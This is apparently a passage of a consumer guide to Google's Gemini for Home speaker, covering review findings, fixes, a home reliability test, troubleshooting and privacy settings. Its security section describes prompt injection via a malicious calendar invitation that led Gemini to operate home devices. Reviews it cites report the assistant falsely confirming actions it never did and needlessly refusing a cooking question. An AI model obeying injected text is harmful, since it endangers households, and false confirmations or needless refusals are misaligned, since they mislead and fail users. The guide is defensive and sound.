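Four days later, Gizmodo's *A Faster Way of Being Frustrated* (2026) compared the speaker with a Nest Mini that the reviewer had used since 2019. He waited much less for responses and rarely had to repeat himself, but still found Gemini disappointing. Tuohy, however, found the new speaker no faster than a Nest Audio. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Nest Mini has a slower processor than the Nest Audio and upgrading from a Mini may therefore bring a bigger gain in speed.

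Tuohy reported the widest range of failures. When she asked for the song "La Noche de Anoche", Gemini announced the right title but played a different song. When she corrected it, it played another wrong song. It once mistook a thermostat command for a question about home security and told her to upgrade to the Advanced plan for a summary of activity at home. While she was cooking, it refused to tell her when to add the tomatoes until it had verified her voice, although she had already set up Voice Match.

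Television commands were the least reliable in her tests. Gemini sometimes said it was turning on the living room television and opening ESPN, then did nothing. For someone who isn't in the room, this false confirmation is worse than a refusal.

In Android Central's review, the speaker turned lights on in about a second but often took more than 20 seconds to set a timer in the same home and on the same connection. Setting a timer should be simpler because it doesn't involve a lamp or its manufacturer's server, so the fault was probably in Google's software. Restarting the speaker didn't help. The reviewer thought the delay was almost certainly a bug and wrote that Google knew about it. Google had announced faster timers twice in the previous three months, so a general speed claim may not hold for a particular household.

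That reviewer was otherwise happy with the assistant and called Gemini excellent for controlling his home. Every night he asked it to turn off all the lights except the one in the bedroom, much like the request in Google's advertising.

*Google Home Speaker Review: Leading the Pack, Again*, probably first published by WIRED judging by a photo credit, describes a different error. The reviewer's three-storey townhouse has one thermostat for the top floor and another for the lower two. When asked that summer to turn on the air conditioning, Gemini did so at once, but it chose the upstairs system without checking which one the reviewer meant. It also defaulted to an energy-saving mode that left the temperature in the high 70s Fahrenheit, so the reviewer had to ask for 75 degrees.

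When the reviewer made a more specific request, for 75 degrees in the living room "and upstairs too", Gemini set both thermostats correctly. The first command was ambiguous, and a person might also have guessed wrong, but a careful assistant would have asked for clarification.

Morgan's *Google Home Speaker review* for T3 (2026) followed on July 31, after a few weeks of use. Gemini responded smoothly most of the time, but with some serious delays. Most timers rang on time, but when Morgan checked the clock and set one for 20 minutes, the speaker said 12 minutes remained after the full 20 had passed. The speaker also didn't announce a reminder set in the app. She concluded that she would use the speaker for the occasional timer, but not while cooking.

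Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* describes a worse experience. The Australian reviewer wrote that several weeks of use had tempted him to throw the speaker out of a window. He couldn't get it to play the playlist he uses to test every speaker, so he had to request the tracks one at a time. Gemini eventually suggested unplugging the speaker and plugging it back in. Sending music from another device also failed repeatedly, even with the two side by side. He said the switch to Gemini had made his other Google speakers worse as well.

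Between them, these reviewers met every kind of fault, but none counted how many commands succeeded and failed, so readers can't tell whether the speaker got 80% or 98% of them right. Reviewers also try more unusual requests than most families do, which makes failures more likely. In homes with few devices, the assistant has fewer chances to choose the wrong one.

### Response times compared with Alexa+

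Alexa+, Amazon's rival assistant, was faster in both comparisons that gave times. Around the launch, Tuohy asked each assistant in a single sentence to switch off one room, change the thermostat and light a second room. Gemini took 10 seconds and Alexa+ took under three.

In August, BGR's reviewer tested Gemini and Alexa+ side by side on light commands, using an Echo Show 11 and an Echo Dot for Alexa+. Alexa+ typically took about half a second, while Gemini took five to ten seconds. He concluded that Amazon's speakers are "five times faster," but by his own figures they are 10 to 20 times faster. Those figures are rough estimates, and he didn't know what caused the delay.

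For someone who gives 20 light commands a day, a seven-second difference adds up to about 70 minutes a month. The delay is probably more annoying than that total suggests, because people wait in the dark or repeat the command while the first one is still running. BGR's reviewer thought owners who used only Google's speaker wouldn't notice the lag, but that it became obvious with an Echo in the same house.

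Both comparisons predate Google's November updates, so they are poor evidence of the gap in December. Tuohy noted that Alexa was also painfully slow before Amazon substantially improved it.

### The fixes of July to November

Google released its first batch of fixes after the launch in early July. *Gemini won't cut you off as much* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the assistant was more reliable and interrupted people less often. An August update improved control of Spotify, lighting and broadcasts (announcements played on speakers around the home). *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) said on August 24 that people still weren't happy. Users quoted in TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* complained that Google was adding features while leaving others missing or broken.

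The autumn updates came more often. On September 30, Schoon (2026) reported in *Google Home update rolling out with better 'Find My Phone' voice commands* that the update improved smart home control and the command that makes a lost phone ring. A month later, Diaz (2026) wrote in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* that Gemini had struggled recently and that the new update was much needed. According to Keverenge, that update dealt with confused voice commands, silent alarms and disappearing speaker groups.

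The updates most relevant to the summer's reviews came in November. The first, on November 12, sped up setting, checking and cancelling timers and alarms. It also fixed rare cases in which Gemini failed to set a sleep timer, which stops music after a chosen time. On November 25, Keverenge reported that a speed improvement for common smart home commands had reached everyone in early access. Google gave no figure in seconds for either speed improvement.

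Some of these fixes closely match faults that reviewers had described.

| Fault | Reported by | Closest later fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timers take 20 to 25 seconds | Android Central, July | Faster timers and alarms, November 12 |
| Lights take 5 to 10 seconds | BGR, August | Faster common commands, complete by November 25 |
| Gemini picks a thermostat without asking | *Leading the Pack, Again*, summer | A question when several devices match, November 12 |
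| Gemini denies it can do something it can | Tuohy, June | Fewer refusals of complex commands, November 12 |
| Music drops out when sent from another device | Pickr, before November | More consistent transfer of music between speakers, November 25, a related problem |
| A reminder set in the app goes unannounced | Morgan, July | No clear match |
| Gemini says it has turned on the television but hasn't | Tuohy, June | No clear match |

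Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* that the late November updates also reduced visual glitches when people add a Google Home Speaker and fixed a problem with setting up two as a stereo pair.

Users began reporting an improvement at about the same time. Steele quoted one who had switched to Gemini in 2025 and said an update released the previous week had taken the devices "from unusable to usable". Another reported no trouble with four Google Home Speakers and about 20 connected devices. Brady Snyder, a writer at Android Authority, said that timers and lights "suddenly feel snappy". He follows the product for his work, so he probably has a better basis for comparison than most forum users, but he gave no times either. Others in the same discussion still complained of mistakes and inconsistency.

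Grush's favourable account of December 3 is the closest thing to a retest since November 25, but he described living with the assistant and didn't repeat the summer's timings. *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026), published on November 30, is a news report about the updates. Reports of faster responses are consistent enough to believe that something improved, but there is no good basis for saying that lights now take one second or that timers no longer take 20 seconds.

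### A ten-command test at home

Owners can learn more about how the speaker performs in their home by testing it than by reading any review. The following test uses ordinary commands and takes about five minutes a round. Owners can substitute their own room and device names, and swap any command they would never use for one they would.

| | Command | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Turn on the kitchen lights" | Every kitchen light comes on, and no others |
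| 2 | "Turn off all the lights except Anna's bedside lamp" | Only that lamp stays on |
| 3 | "Set a ten-minute pasta timer" | The timer has the right name and length |
| 4 | "How long is left on the pasta timer?" | The answer matches a clock |
| 5 | "Set an alarm for 7 am tomorrow" | Gemini confirms the right time and day |
| 6 | "Add bananas to my shopping list" | Bananas appear once, on the right list |
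| 7 | "Will it rain tomorrow afternoon?" | The answer is for the right place and time |
| 8 | "Play" followed by a song and its artist | That song starts, on the right speaker |
| 9 | "Set the living room to 70 degrees" | The right thermostat changes |
| 10 | "Turn on the hall light and stop the music" | Both happen |

Anna's lamp needs to be on before the second command, or the tester can't tell whether Gemini left it alone. At the end of each round, the tester should cancel the alarm and take bananas off the list. In some rounds, the tester can let the timer run to check that it rings.

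Time of day matters because the home network and Google's servers may be busier at some hours. Testing each command at breakfast, in the early evening and at bedtime for ten days gives 30 tries per command and 300 in all, which takes about two and a half hours in total. A weekend of testing is enough to expose a serious fault, such as a timer that takes 20 seconds to set, but not to measure how often an occasional fault happens.

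The easiest way to time a command is to film it on a phone and measure from the last word to the action. For a lamp, the clock should stop when the light changes, even if Gemini says earlier that it will change it. A command should count as failed only after 30 seconds, since some timers in the July review took almost that long. The record should include the time of day, the delay, which speaker answered, whether the action was correct and how many retries it took.

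If a command works only on the second try, the first try still counts as a failure. Otherwise a speaker that people have to ask twice would score as well as one that always responds the first time.

Recording the median delay and the slowest result gives a better picture of everyday use than the average does. If nine light commands take one second and the tenth takes 20, the average is 2.9 seconds, although no command took about that long. The median, or middle value, is one second.

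Households that still use Google Assistant on older speakers would do well to run the test before they switch to Gemini, because they can't switch back to take the measurements later. People who just bought the new speaker can run it before the shop's return period ends.

### What the numbers mean

Small differences in reliability add up. A household that gives 20 commands a day gives about 600 in 30 days. A speaker that carries out 98% of them fails about 12 times, or roughly three times a week, while one that carries out 90% fails about 60 times, or twice a day. People would soon stop trusting the second speaker, even though it works most of the time.

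Requests with several parts fail more often, because every part has to work. Suppose a good-night command turns off the lights, locks the door, lowers the heating and sets an alarm, and each action succeeds 97% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Someone who uses the command every night would find something wrong about three times a month.

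Failures are often linked. When the internet connection is down, for example, all four actions may fail on the same night. If each action still succeeds 97% of the time overall, linked failures leave more nights without any failure. The share of nights without a failure could be anything from 88% to 97%, so the figure that assumes independent failures is close to the worst case.

A perfect score in a short test is only weak evidence that the speaker is reliable. A speaker that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 tries without a failure. At a failure rate of 5%, that chance rises to about 21%. When a test has no failures, statisticians commonly estimate the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result by dividing three by the number of tries. That gives about 10% for 30 perfect tries and about 1% for 300.

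The rule assumes that the tries are independent. Thirty commands in one evening aren't, because a single network problem could spoil them all or a quiet evening could raise the score, so the test is spread over ten days. The combined score can also hide a problem with one type of command. A speaker that fails all 30 timer commands and nothing else still scores 90%, so each command is worth checking separately.

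How reliable the speaker needs to be depends on the task. Many people would tolerate 12 failures a month if each one only meant repeating a request to turn on a lamp. That rate would be unacceptable for the alarm that gets someone to work, and 30 successful tries wouldn't be enough to rule it out. For important alarms and timers, a phone can provide a free backup.

### Finding the cause of a problem

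When a lamp responds slowly to a spoken command, or doesn't respond at all, a quick check is to tap it in the Google Home app. If the tap works at once, the next step is to try the same command on another Google speaker. It also helps to change one thing at a time and repeat the command several times after each change, since an occasional fault can seem fixed by chance.

Owners should update the app and restart the speaker once before trying more laborious fixes. If the fault persists, Google may need to fix it, and owners can report it through the app. Since April, the app has sent Google more detailed diagnostic information with each report.

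| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every request is slow | Wi-Fi, the internet connection or Google's servers | Try another speaker, move this one nearer the router, then test again at another time of day |
| Timers are slow but lights are quick | A fault in Google's software | Restart once, test again after the next update and report it |
| One lamp is slow or offline, even in the app | The lamp's connection or an expired account link | Try the manufacturer's own app, then relink the account |
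| A lamp works in the app but not by voice | Its name, room or device type | Give it a distinctive name and assign it to the right room |
| The wrong lamp or thermostat responds | Several devices match the request | Name the room or floor in the command |
| The wrong speaker answers | More than one speaker heard the wake phrase | Move them apart, or lower the "Hey Google" sensitivity on the one that shouldn't answer |
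| Gemini responds to other people's conversation | Continued Conversation is keeping the microphone open | Turn the setting off for a few days |
| Gemini says it can't do something | A mistaken refusal, a content filter or a paid feature | Ask again in simpler words, then check the filters and the subscription plan |
| Gemini asks to verify a voice | It hasn't matched the speaker's voice to a household member | Set up Voice Match again for that person |
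| A timer or alarm is wrong | Gemini misheard the time or set it incorrectly | Ask how long is left straight after setting it, and keep a backup on a phone |
| The wrong song plays | An unclear title or a problem with the music service | Include the artist, then try the same song from the service's app |
| Music sent from a phone cuts out | Wi-Fi or Google's casting software | Play the same music over Bluetooth; if it no longer cuts out, look at the Wi-Fi first |
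| Two speakers won't form a stereo pair | The setup fault that Google fixed in late November | Update the app and both speakers, then create the pair again |

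## Setting privacy, access and safety controls

The Google Home Speaker listens constantly for "Hey Google". According to Google's Privacy Hub, the assistant stays in standby mode and sends no speech to anyone until something activates it. It then sends the request to Google's servers.

A sound like the wake phrase or an accidental touch can activate the speaker by mistake. It then sends Google the audio that follows, as it would for a request. Google promises a clear visual signal whenever a home device sends it audio, and this speaker uses its light ring. If the ring glows without a request, the speaker has probably activated by accident, though people who can't see the light will miss this signal.

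Continued Conversation and Gemini Live keep the microphone open without a new wake phrase, so the speaker can pick up remarks meant for someone else in the room. The microphone turns off after a short silence, and Google advises owners to make sure everyone at home knows about this.

### What Google keeps and who sees it

Google saves a transcript of each exchange, including Gemini's answer. It also collects the names of rooms, devices and household members, the state of each device, the household's automations, anything people have asked the assistant to remember, and location information that can include the home address. It saves sound recordings only if the user has turned on "Improve Google services with voice, audio and Gemini Live recordings".

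The Home History setting controls how long Google keeps the transcripts and whether it can use them to train AI models. It's on by default for adults.

| Data | How long Google keeps it | Does Google train AI models on it? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's requests, Home History on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes |
| An adult's requests, Home History off | Up to 24 hours | Not among the uses Google lists |
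| Requests from a guest whose voice it doesn't recognise | "Temporarily", with no period given | No |
| Sound recordings of requests | Not saved unless the user turns on the recordings setting | Only with separate consent |
| Camera clips that an owner donates | Until the owner withdraws them, or 18 months at most | Yes |

Google says that human reviewers, including some from outside companies, may read and annotate transcripts of conversations to improve the assistant. Reviewers don't receive, without separate consent, video, sound recordings or information that identifies a person. Google says it de-identifies the material, but a request can still reveal personal details, as a reminder about a named child's hospital appointment would. Google advises against telling the assistant anything confidential that a reviewer shouldn't see.

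The switch from Google Assistant to Gemini improves privacy around advertising. Google may use the text of a Google Assistant request, even a question about the weather, to personalise adverts, but it says it doesn't use conversations with Gemini for Home to show adverts. Music and video services that the assistant opens still follow their own rules.

### The lawsuit over accidental recordings

Accidental activation led to a seven-year class action in the United States. A federal judge in San Jose approved the settlement on October 13, 2026 (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant had recorded people who hadn't said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google had passed some recordings to outside contractors. They also objected to adverts that followed such recordings (Insurance Journal,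 *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026).

About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo expected buyers of Google devices to receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claimed only that Google had recorded them about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus expenses. When he wrote on October 19, Google's money could not be paid out until the court entered a final judgment.

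Google denied wrongdoing and the case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the recordings were illegal. In 2022 the judge let device buyers sue as a group over breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to let people sue as a group over the accidental recordings themselves. The payout is therefore little indication of how strong the privacy claims were.

The settlement is even less informative about Gemini for Home, which reached its first users six years after the lawsuit began. If Google follows its current rules on recordings and adverts, they address two of the plaintiffs' complaints. Google acknowledges that accidental activation is still possible. The settlement doesn't measure how often it happens, so it can't show whether Gemini activates by mistake less often than Google Assistant did.

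### The microphone switch and activity history

A new owner should find the microphone switch, a physical toggle on the speaker, before changing anything in the app. While the microphone is off, the assistant can't detect "Hey Google" or a smoke alarm, so anyone who pays for alarm alerts won't get them. The switch is useful during a private conversation or when a visitor objects to the speaker.

Google's *Set up Digital Wellbeing* describes Downtime, a schedule during which the speaker ignores most commands, although alarms and timers still work. Google doesn't describe Downtime as turning the microphone off, so it isn't a substitute for the microphone switch.

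Home History is the next setting to check because it is already saving requests. It is in the Google Home app under Home settings, then Privacy. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, users can delete a single request, requests from the last hour, the last day or a chosen period, or everything. Users who turn the setting off must choose between "Turn off", which keeps old requests, and "Turn off and delete activity".

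Google can use requests for AI training until it deletes them, so a shorter deletion period doesn't keep them out of training. People who object to training need to turn Home History off. Leaving it on for the first week may still be worthwhile, to check for requests that nobody remembers making, which are a sign of accidental activation. If there are any, lowering the "Hey Google" sensitivity may help.

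Each adult with a Google Account has to check their own Home History. The person who accepts Google's disclosures during setup accepts them for everyone in the home, including people who join later, and Google leaves it to that person to tell the others.

### Voice Match, then personal results

Several other controls depend on Voice Match, Google's voice recognition, so it makes sense to set it up first. Each person needs their own Google Account and can record only one voice profile. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* advises homes with more than six members to prioritize people who need specific controls, such as children.

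Personal results are answers that draw on someone's Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Photos or private YouTube playlists. With Voice Match on, the assistant shouldn't give them to a voice it doesn't recognise. According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, turning off Voice Match also turns off personal results, but the owner can turn personal results back on without Voice Match. This combination is best avoided because it lets anyone in the room ask for them.

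In its advice about guests, Google warns that a device using Voice Match may also mistake another person's voice, or a recording, for the owner's and give out the owner's information. Turning off personal results is safer on a speaker in a shared room. Owners can set this separately for each device, so a bedroom speaker can still read out the calendar when personal results are off in the kitchen.

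The personal results setting doesn't cover outside services such as Spotify. When a guest asks for music, the assistant plays it from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. If that person hasn't linked the requested service, it uses another member's account. Songs that guests request could therefore appear in a member's listening history.

People who turn Voice Match off for the whole home remove their voice pattern from every device in it. If they turn it off on only one speaker, the pattern stays in the home, and Voice Match turns on automatically for any compatible speaker they add later. The clips they recorded during setup stay in their Google Account until they delete them.

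### Guests

Google's accounts of what happens to a guest's requests are not fully consistent. According to the Privacy Hub, Home History is unavailable to guests and their transcripts are temporary. But Google's advice on guests warns that requests in an unrecognised voice may be saved to the device owner's account, where the owner can read them. Until Google clarifies this, hosts should tell guests that the owner may be able to read their requests.

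Guest Mode may solve the problem. When anyone says "Hey Google, turn on Guest Mode", Google should automatically delete requests from the owner's account and the assistant should stop giving personal results. Anyone can also turn it off by voice, so it protects a guest's privacy better than it protects the owner from a curious guest. Google's *Control your privacy on your shared devices with Guest Mode* still presents it as a Google Assistant feature, while the advice on guests mentions it alongside Gemini for Home. An owner can test whether it works by turning it on and asking about tomorrow's appointments. If the assistant reads them out, Guest Mode isn't working.

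A visitor can turn on the lights by asking the speaker, so they don't need to become a member of the home in the Google Home app. Members get broad control over the home's devices, and Google advises inviting only people the owner trusts.

### Children

Once a household has switched to Gemini for Home, the children who live there can use it too, as Google tells parents. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* offers three settings for answers about sensitive subjects such as violence and explicit content:

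- **Allow all responses** filters answers only for people under 18 whose voices the assistant recognises.
- **Filter responses for guests**, the default, also filters answers for everyone without Voice Match.
- **Filter responses for everyone** includes the adults.

With "Allow all responses", a child who hasn't set up Voice Match counts as a guest and gets unfiltered answers, as does a visiting friend. The default setting prevents this, but if the assistant mistakes a child's voice for a parent's, the child could still hear an adult's answer. Filtering for everyone prevents both problems but also blocks some harmless answers. In May, Google loosened its safeguards for adults so they could ask for things like a margarita recipe.

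Google warns that the filters are imperfect and says parents should supervise. It also recommends telling children that Gemini is an AI tool and that they shouldn't treat it as a friend or give it personal information. Parents can block songs with explicit lyrics and choose which video services work. They can also pause devices or schedule quiet periods for supervised accounts and guests, 9to5Google reported.

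Home History is off and cannot be turned on for children too young to consent to data use in their country. It is off by default for older teenagers, but they can turn it on.

### Who can search the cameras

On the Advanced plan, people can ask the speaker what the cameras recorded, for example "What happened in my home today?" This may be harmless when it concerns the front door, but an indoor camera lets one member of the household ask about another.

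Google lets the people who manage a home limit spoken searches of camera recordings to voices the assistant recognises, or open them to everyone, including guests and children. The restricted setting is the better choice for almost any home with an indoor camera. It may not exclude a child who has set up Voice Match, because Google's wording seems to assume that children haven't. Parents can check by having the child try a search. Spoken search also needs the camera's "Event descriptions" setting, so turning that off for the indoor camera should keep its recordings out of the answers.

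A speaker reads the answer aloud to everyone in the room, whoever asked the question.

Owners can delete one camera's whole video history without affecting the others. Google keeps no backups, according to its *Delete video history and snapshots*, so anyone who might need a clip should save it first. Depending on where they live, owners may have to put up a notice or get consent before a camera records visitors or scans their faces.

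### Clips that owners give to Google

Google doesn't use video from home cameras to improve its AI models unless the owner agrees. It asks for permission when an owner taps thumbs up or thumbs down on a recording. The feedback form includes an optional switch, "Use clip for product improvement and AI model training". Even with the switch off, the form sends the clip to Google with the feedback, and people there may watch it to investigate a problem.

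A donated clip includes its date, time and location. Reviewers see it only after Google has de-identified it, but a video of a living room can still show who lives there. Deleting the original from the camera's history doesn't withdraw the donated copy. The owner has to withdraw it separately under Home settings > Privacy > Data donation. Google then stops using the clip to develop models, but it may still use the clip for troubleshooting and keeps using models already trained on it.

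The feature isn't available in homes with more than one administrator in the Google Home app. Anyone who donates a clip should tell the other people in it.

### When a message contains instructions

A language model receives the user's request and any text it looks up as one stream of words, so it can mistake a sentence in a calendar entry or message for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection. Text written by a stranger might cause an assistant to give a false answer or, if the assistant controls devices, to turn on a heater.

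In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair reported in *Invitation Is All You Need* that a malicious calendar invitation could make Gemini operate lights, shutters and a boiler in a home. Google added defences in response. The research predates Gemini for Home, which reached its first households that October, so it doesn't show whether the speaker has the same weakness today. The underlying problem affects language models in general, and no setting in the Google Home app removes it.

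Households can reduce the risk by turning off personal results on a speaker, which should prevent the assistant from reading most calendar and email text there. Google Calendar also has a setting that keeps invitations from unknown senders off the calendar. The most effective precaution is not to connect any device that could hurt someone if it switched on or opened at the wrong moment.

### Wrong answers and tasks that need a backup

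Google tells users to double-check Gemini's responses and not to rely on them for professional advice. Checking is harder on the Google Home Speaker than on a smart display because the speaker has no screen. Kellen reported that since late November, people with a compatible display have been able to tap "Sources" to see the websites behind an answer. For a question about a medicine dose or a food allergy, it's safer to read a reliable source on a phone.

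Camera descriptions can be wrong too. Google announced in April that it had made them more accurate, and in June that saving a pet's details would reduce misidentifications. Chen and Alexander advertise the question "Is my back gate open?" If the assistant wrongly answers "no", a toddler or a dog could get out. Even when the assistant interprets the footage correctly, a "no" to a question such as whether anyone came to the door may only mean that the camera didn't record a visitor. If the answer matters, it's safer to watch the clip or go and look.

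The same caution applies to automations. One of Google's sample camera triggers is a named person getting out of a car. Google described the feature in May as "still learning", so it's better to have that trigger turn on the porch light than unlock the front door.

| Task | How it could fail | What to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Locking the front door | Gemini says it has locked the door, but the lock hasn't moved | The lock's own app, or a hand on the door |
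| Unlocking the front door | The assistant mistakes someone else's voice, or a recording, for the owner's | A key, a keypad or a phone |
| Detecting smoke or carbon monoxide | The microphone is off, the internet is down or the subscription has lapsed | Working alarms with their own sirens |
| Waking for work or taking medicine | The alarm has the wrong time or doesn't sound | A second alarm on a phone |
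| Running a heater or cooker | It turns on when nobody is there | The appliance's own controls, with someone present |
| Checking on a small child | The camera misses or misdescribes what happened | An adult in the room |
| Calling for help | The assistant misunderstands or can't connect | A phone |

A false confirmation like the one Tuohy got about her television could leave a house open all night if it concerned a lock.

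Phones are becoming a better way to unlock a door than voice commands. Tim (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home Update* on November 11 that Google had begun letting people store a home key in Google Wallet, its payment and ticket app. They can unlock the door by tapping the phone on the lock or walking up to it. The feature is in public preview and needs a compatible Android phone and a lock that supports Aliro, a standard for digital keys.

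### Settings for one family

Suppose Priya and Dan live with their eight-year-old son, Leo, and Priya's father is staying for two weeks. The couple have a Google Home Speaker in the kitchen, another in their bedroom, and an indoor camera in the living room. They subscribe to Advanced. Leo's account allows the family to use Gemini for Home.

| Control | Their choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | On in the kitchen, off in the bedroom when they want privacy | The switch works whatever the app settings are |
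| Home History | Off for both parents after a week of checking; already locked off for Leo | They don't want their requests used for training |
| Sound recordings | Off | They gain little by sharing them |
| Continued Conversation | Off | Four people talk over one another at dinner |
| Voice Match | On for Priya, Dan and Leo | The assistant can filter Leo's answers |
| Personal results | On in the bedroom, off in the kitchen | Nobody can ask for Priya's appointments over breakfast |
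| Response filter | Filter responses for guests | It covers Leo's friends, and Leo if the assistant doesn't recognise him |
| Camera search | Recognised voices only | Priya's father and Leo's friends can't search the recordings |
| Indoor camera | Off while they are at home | Priya's father will spend his evenings in that room |
| Clip donation | Unavailable | Both parents are administrators |

Priya's father counts as a guest, so he gets filtered answers. If that annoys him, the parents can allow all responses for two weeks, but then Leo's friends will get unfiltered answers too, and so will Leo when the assistant doesn't recognise him. Setting up Voice Match for Priya's father avoids this, because the assistant will recognise him as an adult. It would also let him search the camera recordings, so the parents have to weigh his unfiltered answers against the privacy of those recordings.

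They can test the settings in a few minutes. Priya's father and Leo each ask the kitchen speaker what is on Priya's calendar and what the living room camera saw that day. The assistant should refuse Priya's father both times and shouldn't give Leo his mother's calendar. If it tells Leo what the camera saw, his parents can turn off event descriptions for that camera and repeat the test. Google says that changes to who belongs to a home can take up to five minutes to take effect, so a change that seems to have failed may just need more time.
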